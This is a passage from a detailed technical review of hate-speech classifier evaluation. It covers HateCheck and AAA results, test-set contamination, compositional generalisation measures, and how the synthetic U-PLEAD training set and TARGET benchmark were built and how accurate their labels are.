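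The same effect probably explains why the Waseem-trained BERT labelled 92.5% of HateCheck's quoting counter-speech correctly but only 35.2% of the quoted posts from its own test set. The Davidson-trained BERT of Röttger and colleagues labelled 26.6% of the same HateCheck cases correctly. Waseem's tweets cover only sexism and racism, so a classifier trained on them may not recognise a quoted insult about disabled people as abusive. A counter-speech score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the classifier would flag the quoted phrase on its own.

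Models trained on the same data can score quite differently. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata trained RoBERTa five times on one dataset, changing only the random seed. All five models had an F1 of about 80%. Two with identical F1 scores differed by 12 points on AAA, and another such pair differed by 20 points on HateCheck's examples of attacks on individuals. Researchers therefore need to train each classifier several times before crediting a gap of that size to the training data or the method.

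### Having an ability and generalising

These tests help to show whether a classifier has a particular ability, such as telling negated hate from a threat, and whether it generalises, meaning that it handles something its training set lacked. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose two classifiers both get 90% of HateCheck's negated sentences right, but one was trained on thousands of negated sentences and the other on none. They have the same ability, but only the second has shown that it generalises to negation. A researcher has to know the training sets to tell them apart.

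Low scores are similarly ambiguous. Röttger and colleagues note that a model can fail a test because its training data has a gap or because its architecture can't capture the pattern. They also warn that passing a test shows only that the model lacks one weakness.

AAA comes closer to a generalisation test because it uses the training set. Its two hashtag edits reverse a pattern in the training data by adding words associated with abuse to harmless posts, and words associated with harmless posts to abusive ones. The quotation edit and the added abusive post do not depend on the training data, so they test abilities rather than generalisation. The single AAA score combines both kinds of evidence.

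Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested generalisation by training BERT on part of the suite. They left out one group, one of the 29 tests, or one of HateCheck's 11 classes of tests, such as negation, at a time. They compared the results with those of BERT trained only on tweets.

Training on the rest of HateCheck improved accuracy on a group or single test that was left out, with larger gains for groups. It did not help when a whole class was left out. The group results are less impressive because the templates are the same for every group. For a classifier that has learned from "I hate Muslims" and "I hate immigrants", only one word is new in "I hate women". This cleanly tests an unseen target with familiar expressions, but it omits the stereotypes and coded terms that distinguish real attacks on one group from attacks on another.

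After training on HateCheck, BERT performed significantly worse on real tweets. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. BERT gave it a 98% probability of being non-hateful before the training and 1% afterwards. In HateCheck, only hateful cases have spaces between the letters, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. This would have raised its HateCheck score, and the problem showed up only on the real tweets.

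A follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), applies the design to other language tasks and calls the ordinary use of a suite "unseen evaluation". Here "unseen" means only that the training set contained none of the suite's sentences, though it could contain thousands of similar ones.

### Public suites in the training data

Many current models may have been trained on the test sentences. Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck's sentences and labels online, where anyone collecting training data can find them. Melis and colleagues could rule out exposure for only one of their three models, Flan-T5, because they found no clear information about the training data of Llama-3 and Mistral.

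The most suspicious score is an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, or roughly three mistakes in 3,728 cases. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports it for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for hate and other harms. The paper mainly studies hate speech written by language models. It tests eight detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled statements about 34 identity groups, produced by six models. The endpoint's F1 was 0.852 on these statements and 0.632 on human-written comments from Measuring Hate Speech. Shen and colleagues suggest that HateCheck may be part of the endpoint's training data.

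Clear sentences alone would not explain such a score. The four models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 differed from HateCheck on the line between hate and general abuse often enough to stay below 0.97 in balanced accuracy. To reach 0.999, a detector must match nearly every such decision. The endpoint may do so partly because it scores harassment separately from hate, and so may classify insults to individuals as HateCheck does. That would not explain its near-perfect results on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The evidence is still circumstantial, since nobody outside OpenAI can search the endpoint's training data as Shubeli and colleagues searched OLMo's.

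The endpoint's score also varied within Shen and colleagues' data, from 0.905 on statements by GPT-3.5 to 0.658 on those by GPT-4, although the prompts and annotators were the same. Only the model writing the statements changed by design, but the proportion of hateful statements (a prior shift) and the vocabulary changed with it. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 statements were hateful, compared with 31% for GPT-4, and GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless statements, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5.

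Rewording a test suite that has leaked into training data may not make it useful again. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, training on masked or altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. Template suites are especially vulnerable because every template already exists in several near-copies. A model that has learned the label of a sentence about Muslims can reuse it for the same sentence about any other group, and possibly for a translation.

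If HateCheck leaked into the training data of Hy4 and DeepSeek, their balanced accuracy may be inflated, because a model trained on the answers can pass a test without having the ability it measures. Their gaps for women would still be credible, because training on the answers is unlikely to make a model miss attacks on women in particular.

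## Composing a balanced training set from labelled parts

Templates supply the combinations of target and expression that collected data lack, but researchers mostly use them for testing. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues wrote such combinations for training instead, so that a classifier is trained on every group paired with every kind of attack. The idea comes from research on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts.

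### Known parts in new combinations

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

In the next split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, such as "walk twice". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", yet the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Adding "jump" combinations to the training set gradually raised accuracy on the rest, to 38.3% with 8 combinations and 88.4% with 32.

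According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), several newer methods reach near-perfect accuracy on SCAN, but they need either extra training data or special architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. Varied data can be enough for an ordinary Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), adding more varied constructions to the training data raised accuracy on the hardest kind of generalisation in COGS, a similar benchmark, from about 2% to above 90%.

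### Measuring how new the combinations are

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to measure how differently a training set and a test set combine the same parts. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. A good test set has nearly the same distribution of atoms as the training set but a very different distribution of compounds. For example, a model could be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and tested on "Who produced Inception?"

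Let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how similar the two distributions are:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get two divergences:

- atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5, computed over atoms
- compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1, computed over compounds

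Because α is small for compounds, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than its exact share. The invented shares below show the effect.

| Post | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are parasites" | 49% | 0% |
| "Women belong in the kitchen" | 49% | 0% |
| "Immigrants belong in the kitchen" | 1% | 50% |
| "Women are parasites" | 1% | 50% |

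Each target and each expression appears in half of the posts on both sides, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or 0.32. If the two rare posts were missing from training, it would be 1. With α = 0.5, it would be 0.86 even with them. (The full method also weights compounds, so that a compound and the larger one containing it don't both count.)

Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions about films, people and companies from a set of rules, so they knew the atoms and compounds in each question. The task was to translate each question into a database query. Three network architectures got 97% to 99% right on random splits and 15% to 19% right on splits with the highest compound divergence the researchers could find while holding atom divergence to about 0.02. Across all splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation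 in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%.

To use this method on hate speech, one needs to know the parts of every post.

### Allowing new parts in the test

The classical definition of compositional generalisation requires every part of a test example to occur in training, so that only the combination is new. *COGS* (2020) applies it strictly, and none of its test combinations occur in the training set. Calabrese and colleagues relax the definition by letting some targets and expressions appear only at test time.

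One reason is that the classical design tests new pairs, which requires leaving some pairs out of training, while they want a training set that covers everything an expression can do. The pairs left out might also be ones that hardly anyone writes, which would make the test unrealistic.

Another aim is to test changes that moderators actually face, such as a policy that starts to protect pregnancy or an event like the Covid-19 pandemic that brings new attacks on Asian people. Here the part itself is new to the classifier, which has to rely on what it learned about the word in pretraining.

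Because of this reliance, something "unseen" in training may still be familiar from pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in several benchmarks with words that were also absent from the models' pretraining data. The accuracy of pretrained models fell drastically, while that of models without pretraining did not. Success with a word that is missing only from the training set may therefore depend largely on pretraining. The same applies to TARGET, since Mongolians are absent from U-PLEAD but appear in the pretraining data of any large language model. A test on posts about Mongolians shows whether a classifier can apply the policy to a group for which it has no labelled examples, which is also what a moderator needs after a policy change.

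### Slots and intents in PLEAD

The parts come from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata annotated. They took the posts from the Dynamic dataset, whose annotators had recorded which policy rule each hateful post broke. Each hateful intent corresponds to a policy rule and has its own slots, and crowdworkers marked the span of text that filled each slot.

| Intent | Slots that must all be filled | Posts |
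|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison | 883 |
| Threatening | target, protected characteristic, threatening speech | 585 |
| Derogation | target, protected characteristic, derogatory or negative opinion | 994 |
| Support for hate crimes | hate entity, support | 173 |
| Not hateful | anything else | 900 |

A hate entity is a person, organisation or event known for hatred, and "support" is a phrase that endorses it, such as "was right all along". Another slot, negative stance, holds words the post's author uses to reject a hateful message, such as "It's nonsense to say". A post is hateful if and only if all the slots of at least one hateful intent are filled and the negative stance slot is empty.

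Each post's annotation is a small tree, with the intent at the root, the slots below it and the spans at the leaves.

```
not hateful
├── target: "Artists"
└── dehumanising comparison: "are parasites"
```

The tree for "Immigrants are parasites" has a third branch because "Immigrants" names both the target and the protected characteristic. With this branch, all three slots for dehumanisation are filled, so the rule returns that intent.

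Three crowdworkers annotated each post, and they often marked different words. For derogatory opinions in hateful posts, the words two workers both marked made up only 46% of the longer span on average. Much of this disagreement was harmless, because a post can contain two insulting phrases and either is a valid answer. An expert reviewed half the annotations and approved more than 90% of them in nearly every category.

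PLEAD is not a balanced training set. Of its 919 dehumanising comparisons, 883 (96%) are in posts labelled as dehumanisation, and 585 of its 633 threats (92%) are in posts labelled as threatening. A model could predict the intent from the comparison alone, without checking whether the policy protects the target. The annotation procedure produced part of this pattern, because crowdworkers marked one opinion per post and, in hateful posts, looked only for the slots of the recorded intent. A threat inside a dehumanising post therefore has no label.

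### A grammar for hate speech

Calabrese and colleagues wrote a formal grammar to recombine the parts. Its rules rewrite a starting symbol step by step until only spans of text remain. The symbols below stand for the slots. A target and its protected characteristic, if it has one, share a symbol because they depend on each other.

| Symbol | Stands for |
|---|---|
| T | target, with any protected characteristic |
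| E | hate entity |
| D | dehumanising comparison |
| Th | threat |
| N | negative or derogatory opinion |
| S | support for hate crimes |
| Ns | negative stance |
| C | harmless context |

Three production rules build the structure (ε is the empty string, and a vertical bar separates alternatives):

- Start → C P | C W | C W P
- W → ε | T W | E W
- P → ε | D P | Th P | N P | S P | Ns P

W produces a list of the people or entities in the post, and P produces a list of expressions. Further rules replace each symbol with any PLEAD span that carries the matching label. The spans for C come from harmless posts with the target removed. To produce the post about the friend's daughter who "is mixed race", the grammar rewrites Start as C W and W as T. It then fills T with the girl and her protected characteristic, and C with "I love it when she comes along with us". The printed grammar includes a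 C in every derivation, but many of the trees that Calabrese and colleagues list have none, so the context is evidently optional.

Pairing every span with every other would produce far too many posts, so Calabrese and colleagues grouped equivalent spans. They used Sentence-BERT, which maps phrases with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and merged neighbouring vectors into clusters. "Burned" and "burn to the ground", for example, ended up in the same cluster of threats. For protected targets they used PLEAD's group labels, which put "woman", "she" and "her" under women. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate more spans for slots that had few. They kept the 40 largest clusters each of protected targets and hate entities, and the 20 largest of every other kind.

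### Five constraints that conflict

The trees for the training set had to meet five constraints.

- **C1:** Each target, protected or not, appears equally often in every class, meaning every intent.
- **C2:** Each dehumanising comparison, threat, negative opinion and expression of support has the same relative frequency in every class.
- **C3:** Each hate entity appears equally often in every class.
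- **C4:** Each expression of negative stance appears equally often in every class.
- **C5:** Each target and each hate entity appears equally often with each comparison, threat, negative opinion and expression of support.

The simplest dehumanising structure is a protected target with a comparison and nothing else. There are 40 clusters of protected targets and 20 of comparisons, which makes 800 pairs. Calabrese and colleagues generated 16 trees for each pair, so this structure has

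40 × 20 × 16 = 12,800 trees.

"Are parasites" and its equivalents appear 16 times with each of the 40 groups, including immigrants and women. The spans used from a cluster vary in the wording of each tree where the cluster has enough of them.

The constraints conflict when the expression is support for hate crimes. C5 requires a protected target such as women to appear as often with each expression of support as with each comparison, say n times. But support makes a post hateful only if the post praises a hate entity. A post that combines women with "was right all along" praises no hate entity, so all n posts are non-hateful and use up the target's quota of non-hateful posts under C1.

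Every post that combines women with a comparison must then count as dehumanisation, so the set cannot include counter-speech that quotes the comparison to reject it. Nearly all the non-hateful posts about women would also pair the group with misplaced praise, and a model could learn that pattern instead of the policy.

Calabrese and colleagues resolved this by splitting the slots of a post into a main tree, which determines the intent, and injected slots, which belong to other opinions in the same post and don't affect the intent. They could then put m of the n required pairs of women and support in main trees and the other o in posts where the support is injected, so that n = m + o. Here is an invented post of this kind.

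```
hateful
├── dehumanisation (main tree)
│   └── target: "immigrants"
│       ├── protected characteristic: "immigrants"
│       └── dehumanising comparison: "are parasites"
├── not hateful (injected)
│   └── target: "artists"
│       ├── negative opinion: "are so nasty"
│       └── threat: "will regret this"
└── not hateful (injected)
    └── target: unspecified
        ├── negative opinion: "makes no sense"
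        └── support: "was right all along"
```

The injected branches must stay harmless under the policy, so Calabrese and colleagues never attached an injected comparison, threat or negative opinion to a protected target, and never attached injected support to a hate entity.

### How balanced the result is

Calabrese and colleagues list every tree structure with its count. Adding up the counts by intent gives the following totals.

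| Intent | No injected slots | Injected slots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 12,800 | 25,600 | 38,400 |
| Threatening | 12,800 | 25,600 | 38,400 |
| Derogation | 12,800 | 25,600 | 38,400 |
| Support for hate crimes | 3,200 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| Not hateful | 234,400 | 25,600 | 260,000 |
| Total | 276,000 | 108,800 | 384,800 |

The injection works as intended for the three largest hateful intents. The 38,400 threatening trees contain 38,400 dehumanising comparisons, as do the 38,400 derogatory trees. A comparison nearly determines a post's intent in PLEAD, but in U-PLEAD it barely helps distinguish between these three intents.

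Calabrese and colleagues call the dataset "mostly" balanced. Protected targets appear in 38,400 trees for each of these three intents, in 76,800 non-hateful trees, and in no trees that support hate crimes. About 68% of all trees are non-hateful, and many of those consist of a single expression with no target, such as a threat aimed at nobody in particular.

The injected slots also introduce a correlation with hate, since 76% of the trees that have them are hateful, compared with 15% of the trees that don't. Trees with injected slots tend to produce long posts that jump between subjects, so a model trained only on U-PLEAD could learn to associate rambling posts with hate. Injecting slots equally often into hateful and non-hateful trees would fix this, but capping the length of the trees would not.

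### From trees to posts

Two language models turned the trees into text. Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model whose developers had removed refusals and moralising replies from its training data, wrote the first draft. Its prompt contained the spans, the role of each (for instance, that a group "is target of the opinion" in another span) and a few PLEAD posts with a similar structure as examples. The prompt also included an instruction not to begin the post with the target, because a classifier might otherwise learn to look for targets at the start.

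GPT-3.5-Turbo then revised the draft for fluency. If a required span was missing, the model made further attempts, with instructions to copy every span into the post and mark where each one began and ended. Calabrese and colleagues accepted a reworded span only if it fell into the same cluster as the original. They discarded the 5.34% of the 384,800 trees whose posts still lacked a span. The remaining 364,261 posts, each paired with its tree, make up U-PLEAD.

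The procedure checks that each post contains the required spans, but not that its meaning matches the tree. For example, a post can contain both "immigrants" and "are parasites" but call someone else parasites. Nobody checked the training posts by hand, and Calabrese and colleagues argue that the size of the dataset makes up for the noise. That is plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but less so for systematic ones. If the two models tend to soften attacks on certain groups, generating more posts with them will repeat the mistake. When an expert checked a sample of TARGET, whose posts the same two models wrote, about a quarter had the wrong intent.

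### The case for and against implausible pairings

U-PLEAD pairs every target with every expression, so it contains many posts that no real person would write. Calabrese and colleagues included them on purpose. Comparisons to terrorists mostly target Muslims, and a model that sees them only in that context may not recognise the same comparison when it targets Hungarians. It may also treat any mention of Muslims as evidence of hate. Pairing the comparison equally often with every group removes both associations. Leaving out the implausible pairs would bring them back, because those pairs are implausible precisely when the stereotype is usually applied to another group. The SCAN experiments also support broad coverage, since accuracy rose substantially as "jump" appeared in more combinations.

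Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can easily go too far or not far enough. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn. U-PLEAD doesn't go that far, because a post that attacks a protected target with a comparison is still hateful unless its author rejects the attack. But it leaves a link between injected slots and hate, so there its balancing doesn't go far enough.

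They also argue that some correlations are worth learning. Most text leaves a great deal unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. This matters for coded hate speech, such as "control" in antisemitic posts. A model trained to read every expression the same way, whatever the target, has learned to ignore the target as a clue to meaning.

Pairing some expressions with a different target makes the label doubtful. One PLEAD post complains about a breastfeeding woman and says she "can do it at home", which the crowdworkers marked as a negative opinion. The phrase is hostile because of what "it" refers to. Said of artists or Hungarians, the phrase is merely puzzling, but the grammar would still treat it as a negative opinion. Explicit expressions such as "are parasites" keep their meaning with any group of people, so the method suits them better than implicit ones. PLEAD mixes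 the two, because Calabrese, Ross and Lapata merged implicit abuse into the derogation intent.

Zhang and colleagues made the opposite trade-off in PersonaHate. They also balanced their 67,452 synthetic training posts across groups and labels, but they let language models choose the words while playing a described character. Six automatic judges then labelled each post by vote. Human raters gave the posts 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for human-written posts from HateXplain. But Zhang and colleagues didn't control which expressions went with which group, so the models could repeat the usual stereotypes. The posts also have no labelled spans, so a researcher can't tell which combinations a classifier has never seen.

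Calabrese and colleagues reduce the effect of implausible posts on the model by mixing them with real ones. In their main experiments, U-PLEAD posts replace only part of the PLEAD training set, and the remaining human-written posts give the model ordinary examples. A model trained on U-PLEAD alone tends to find far more slots in a real post than annotators marked, because so many U-PLEAD posts contain several opinions at once.

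## Eight tests for unseen targets, expressions and combinations

U-PLEAD pairs every group it mentions with every kind of attack, so training on it exposes a classifier to all of those pairs. To test such classifiers on something new, Calabrese and colleagues built TARGET (Testing Atomic Reasoning in Generalisation of Expressions and Targets), which contains 10,593 synthetic posts in eight tests. Every test includes at least one part that U-PLEAD lacks.

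### What is new in each test

T1 combines a new target with a known expression. U-PLEAD has phrases like "are parasites" but does not include Hungarians as a target, so "Hungarians are parasites" would fit T1. T2 combines a known target with a new expression. T3 uses known targets and known expressions but adds a new way of rejecting the message, like "It's nonsense to say". In T4, both the target and the expression are new. T1b to T4b follow the same pattern with hate entities instead of targets and support for hate crimes instead of attacks.

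In the table, an attack is a dehumanising comparison, a threat or a negative opinion.

| Test | Parts of each post | Absent from U-PLEAD | Intents that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | target, attack | target | dehumanisation, threatening, derogation, not hateful |
| T2 | target, attack | attack | dehumanisation, threatening, derogation, not hateful |
| T3 | target, attack, negative stance | negative stance | not hateful |
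| T4 | target, attack | target and attack | dehumanisation, threatening, derogation, not hateful |
| T1b | hate entity, support | hate entity | support for hate crimes |
| T2b | hate entity, support | support | support for hate crimes |
| T3b | hate entity, support, negative stance | negative stance | not hateful |
| T4b | hate entity, support | hate entity and support | support for hate crimes |

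No post in T1, T2 or T4 rejects its own message, so a post there can be non-hateful only if its target is unprotected. Some of these posts are easy to classify. One T1 example in the paper complains about a grotesque-looking house and a city full of rats, and a house is not a protected group under any policy. "Artists are parasites" is harder because artists are a group of people, so the label depends on which groups the policy protects.

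Five of the eight tests each contain a single intent. A classifier that answered "not hateful" to everything would get every post in T3 and T3b right and every post in T1b, T2b and T4b wrong. A classifier that treated any praise as support for a hate crime would get every post in those last three tests right. To detect this error, T1b would need posts that use the same words about something harmless, such as "The village choir was right all along".

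### Where the new parts come from

U-PLEAD already used every protected group in PLEAD, so Calabrese and colleagues had to add new ones. They chose three characteristics that PLEAD lacks (pregnancy, serious disease and veteran status) and eleven new groups within characteristics that PLEAD covers (Czechs, Hungarians, Ukrainians, Mongolians, Nepalese, Sri Lankans, Taiwanese, Colombians, Puerto Ricans, Arab Americans and Pacific Islanders). OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote pairs of spans, one for the target and one that reveals the characteristic, such as "the couple" with "parenting classes". Calabrese and colleagues read the pairs and removed unsuitable ones. They acknowledge that some of the remaining pairs reflect cultural biases, especially in the personal names attached to certain ethnicities.

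The eleven groups and the three characteristics test different things. A classifier that has learned that attacks on Polish people are hateful can extend this to Czechs. But nothing in U-PLEAD's labels indicates that a policy protects veterans but not artists. A classifier that treats military service as a profession would label an attack on veterans "not hateful", which is a reasonable inference from its training labels. The change is concept shift if the policy behind those labels left veterans out, and covariate shift if the policy always covered them but no training post mentioned them. T1 gives a single score for these posts and the ones about Czechs and Mongolians.

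U-PLEAD used the largest PLEAD clusters, so the other new parts come from the smaller ones it left out. The expressions in T2 are therefore absent from U-PLEAD and probably also rarer or odder than those in it, and either property could make them harder to recognise.

Some of the new parts are strange, perhaps because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied extra spans for slots such as hate entities. The hate entity in one published T1b post is the adjective "Despotic", and in a T4b post it seems to be "greeting-master". A moderator would not care if a classifier failed to recognise a greeting-master as a hateful organisation.

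### New to which training set?

The leftover clusters group spans from PLEAD, and the published version specifies that these come from its training set. If T2's expressions come from the same pool, they are new to a classifier trained only on U-PLEAD but familiar to one trained on PLEAD, which the paper doesn't discuss. This is an inference, since Calabrese and colleagues don't report how many TARGET spans occur in PLEAD's training posts. Their remark that a PLEAD-trained model tested on U-PLEAD saw all the spans during training supports it, because U-PLEAD's spans come from the same clustering.

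| Test | For a classifier trained on U-PLEAD alone | For a classifier trained on PLEAD alone |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | new target, known attack | new protected group, known attack |
| T2 | known target, new attack | both probably known, perhaps never together |
| T4 | both new | new protected group, attack probably known |

Calabrese and colleagues say that the tests measure generalisation only for models trained on U-PLEAD and are just a difficult benchmark for others. But their main comparison is between models trained on PLEAD and models trained on a mixture of PLEAD and U-PLEAD. The PLEAD-trained models have probably seen most of T2's expressions with the correct slot label, while the mixture keeps only some of the posts that contain them. This should favour the PLEAD-trained models on T2 and T4, so any advantage of the mixture on those tests is unlikely to come from having seen the expressions.

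### Writing the posts

For each test, Calabrese and colleagues generated 2,000 trees and had Vicuna and GPT-3.5-Turbo turn them into posts, as they had for U-PLEAD. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only one attempt per post and discarded every post that lacked a required span. This left posts for 10,593 of the 16,000 trees, a loss of 34%, compared with 5% for U-PLEAD, where the model could try again. The remaining posts are presumably those whose parts fit together easily, so TARGET probably under-represents the most unnatural pairings.

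Even so, some surviving posts make little sense. One T1 post is about the Wang family, who are Taiwanese and who "have been predating on is my pastime for years". Its author now plans to take revenge on them. The tree behind it is

```
threatening
└── target: "The Wang Family"
    ├── protected characteristic: "Taiwanese"
    └── threatening speech: "predating on is my pastime"
```

PLEAD spans can join words that were not adjacent in the original post. The original was probably a sentence like "predating on [group] is my pastime", and without the group, the remaining words don't fit grammatically into any sentence. In the new post, the Wang family are the predators, so the span is no longer a threat against them. The label "threatening" is still right, but only because of the sentence about revenge, which is not in the tree.

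### The missing test with known parts

If we sort the tests about targets by what is new, one combination is missing.

| | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known target | no test | T2 |
| New target | T1 | T4 |

Posts in the empty cell would pair a U-PLEAD target with a U-PLEAD attack, and the same two models would write them in the same way. A classifier's accuracy on these posts, A, would measure how well it handles this kind of text when nothing in it is new. Let A1, A2 and A4 be its accuracies on T1, T2 and T4. A new target lowers accuracy by A − A1 points when the attack is known and by A2 − A4 points when the attack is also new. TARGET provides A2 − A4 but not A − A1.

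Suppose a classifier scores 60% on T1, 58% on T2 and 52% on T4. If it would score 75% on known parts, a new target alone lowers its score by 15 points and a new attack alone by 17. If it would score 61%, the drops are 1 and 3 points, and its main problem is with the synthetic posts in general, or with their labels. The three published scores would be the same in both cases. Taking the difference between A and A1 would also remove most of the effect of wrong labels, which should lower both about equally.

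The missing posts would also help with T3, which tests whether a classifier detects that an author is rejecting an attack. All of T3's posts are non-hateful, and the empty cell should contain the same attacks without the rejection. Labelling "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" as non-hateful is evidence that the classifier detects the rejection only if it also flags "Polish people are nasty".

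This baseline would have taken little extra work, since it needs only another 2,000 trees with known spans. In the closest experiment in the paper, Calabrese and colleagues trained and tested Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on separate samples of U-PLEAD. But the model only had to mark threats, and the U-PLEAD posts had more complicated trees and more rounds of correction than TARGET's.

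TARGET also has no classical test of compositional generalisation, in which the parts are known and only their combinations are new. Such a test isn't possible for pairs of target and attack if the classifier was trained on all of U-PLEAD, because U-PLEAD was designed to contain every pair. T2 comes closer to the classical test for a classifier trained on PLEAD, because PLEAD probably contains both parts of a pair but may not contain them together.

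*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, applies the full design to nine versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It uses synthetic test sets in which the pairings of objects and properties were fully seen, partly unseen or fully unseen in training. Accuracy fell steadily from the fully seen set to the fully unseen one. Because the images are otherwise of the same kind, the fall from the fully seen set can be attributed to novelty.

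### How accurate the labels are

Calabrese and colleagues asked one domain expert to check 100 posts from each test for fluency, correct intent, an accurate tree and correct slot labels. The 95% sampling margins below are for 800 posts and are calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/800), where p is the measured share.

| Property | Share of posts | Number out of 800 | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 93.5% | 748 | ±1.7 |
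| Correct intent | 76.25% | 610 | ±2.9 |
| Accurate tree | 69.5% | 556 | ±3.2 |
| All slot labels correct | 92.25% | 738 | ±1.9 |

About a quarter of TARGET's labels are wrong, probably between 21% and 27%. The slot labels are much more accurate than the trees, probably because a tree also records whom an expression is aimed at. A post can contain "Taiwanese" and a threat, both with the right slot labels, while the threat is aimed at somebody else, as in the post about the Wang family.

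The three-point margin covers only sampling error, and it applies to the average over all eight tests. Calabrese and colleagues publish no figures for single tests, where the margin would be about eight points with 100 posts. An average of 76% could include a T3 with nearly perfect labels and a T4b with half its labels wrong. The published T4b example, which contains the word "greeting-master", gives some reason to suspect the latter.

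The expert's judgement is another source of error. Calabrese and colleagues assume that the policy gives every post a single true label, which is a reasonable basis for asking one expert. But trained annotators who share written guidelines can still disagree a good deal, as the 12 teams who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues did. The expert also checked labels that were already assigned, and people tend to accept a label they are shown. The true label accuracy may therefore be somewhat below 76%.

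Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) checked a similar product more thoroughly in *GPT-HateCheck*. They had GPT-3.5 write new posts for most of HateCheck's 29 tests and used a second model to filter out posts that didn't follow the instruction. For example, a post meant to contain a negation had to entail the hypothesis "That text contains a negation". The filter removed about a fifth of the 5,874 posts. Three crowdworkers judged each of 951 posts sampled before filtering, all either about trans people or about no protected group. Of the sampled posts that passed the filter, 92.65% matched the intended label of hateful or not hateful.

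That is far above TARGET's 76.25%, although the same family of models generated both sets. Jin and colleagues left the wording to the model, and their label has two values instead of five, so there were fewer possible errors. Their crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether a post was hateful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63) but hardly better than chance on whether it fitted its intended test (0.05). An expert who repeated the second task accepted 88.57% of the filtered posts, compared with 78.57% for the crowd's majority vote. Judgements of whether a post matches its intended structure evidently depend on who makes them, and TARGET's figure for accurate trees comes from one person.

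The paper's introduction describes each test as represented by about 1,000 "manually validated" posts. The abstract of the June 2025 preprint by Calabrese and colleagues also used those words, for about 8,000 posts in total, but the published abstract does not. This is hard to reconcile with the only manual check of finished posts that the paper reports, which covered 800 posts, or 7.6% of the benchmark. Nothing indicates that anyone removed or corrected the faulty ones.

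The other statement is that GPT-3.5-Turbo "attempts to convert hateful posts into non-hateful ones" in only 29.30% of cases. The paper doesn't say what this is a percentage of. It can't be the 800 checked posts or the 190 with a wrong intent, because no whole number of posts out of either total gives 29.30%. It could be the hateful posts in the sample. If the intents in T1, T2 and T4 are evenly spread, about 525 posts would be hateful and the model would have tried to soften about 154 of them, which could account for most of the 190 wrong labels. Or it could be the hateful posts with a wrong intent, in which case softening accounts for at most 55 errors.

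The difference matters because a softened post keeps its hateful label, so a classifier that correctly calls it harmless is counted as missing hate speech. This would affect T1b, T2b and T4b most, since all their posts are labelled hateful, and would hardly affect T3 and T3b.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

A 2022 experiment that Calabrese and colleagues cite shows how much familiarity from pretraining can inflate a score. It used COGS, in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas and some words appear in only one role in the training set. "Hedgehog", for example, occurs in training only as part of a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the model is then tested on "The cat saw the hedgehog". But T5 had already been pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, which must have contained "hedgehog" in every grammatical role.

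The researchers therefore replaced each restricted word with something absent from T5's pretraining text. In one version, they used made-up strings such as "bahufowu" and searched the text to confirm that it didn't contain them. In another, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary. A language model learns a list of numbers for each token during pretraining, so a new token starts without any learned meaning. After training on the modified data, accuracy on the whole generalisation test fell from 83% with real words to 64–69% with made-up strings, and to at most 32% with new tokens.

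As a control to help work out what went wrong, they also tested the replaced words in sentences where each word kept its role from training. The table compares the two conditions and excludes test sentences with entirely new structures.

| Restricted word | Accuracy, new role | Accuracy, same role as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Real word | 96% | 97% |
| Made-up string | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New token, random starting values | 37% | 79% |
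| New token, other starting values | 7% | 38–40% |

The made-up strings were about as hard in the familiar role as in the new one, so most of that loss seems to come from the strangeness of the strings. With new tokens, the model did much worse when the role changed, which looks like a real failure to generalise. Pretraining could even hurt performance. A small T5 without pretraining reached 75% on the new-token test, while the fully pretrained version reached 28%.

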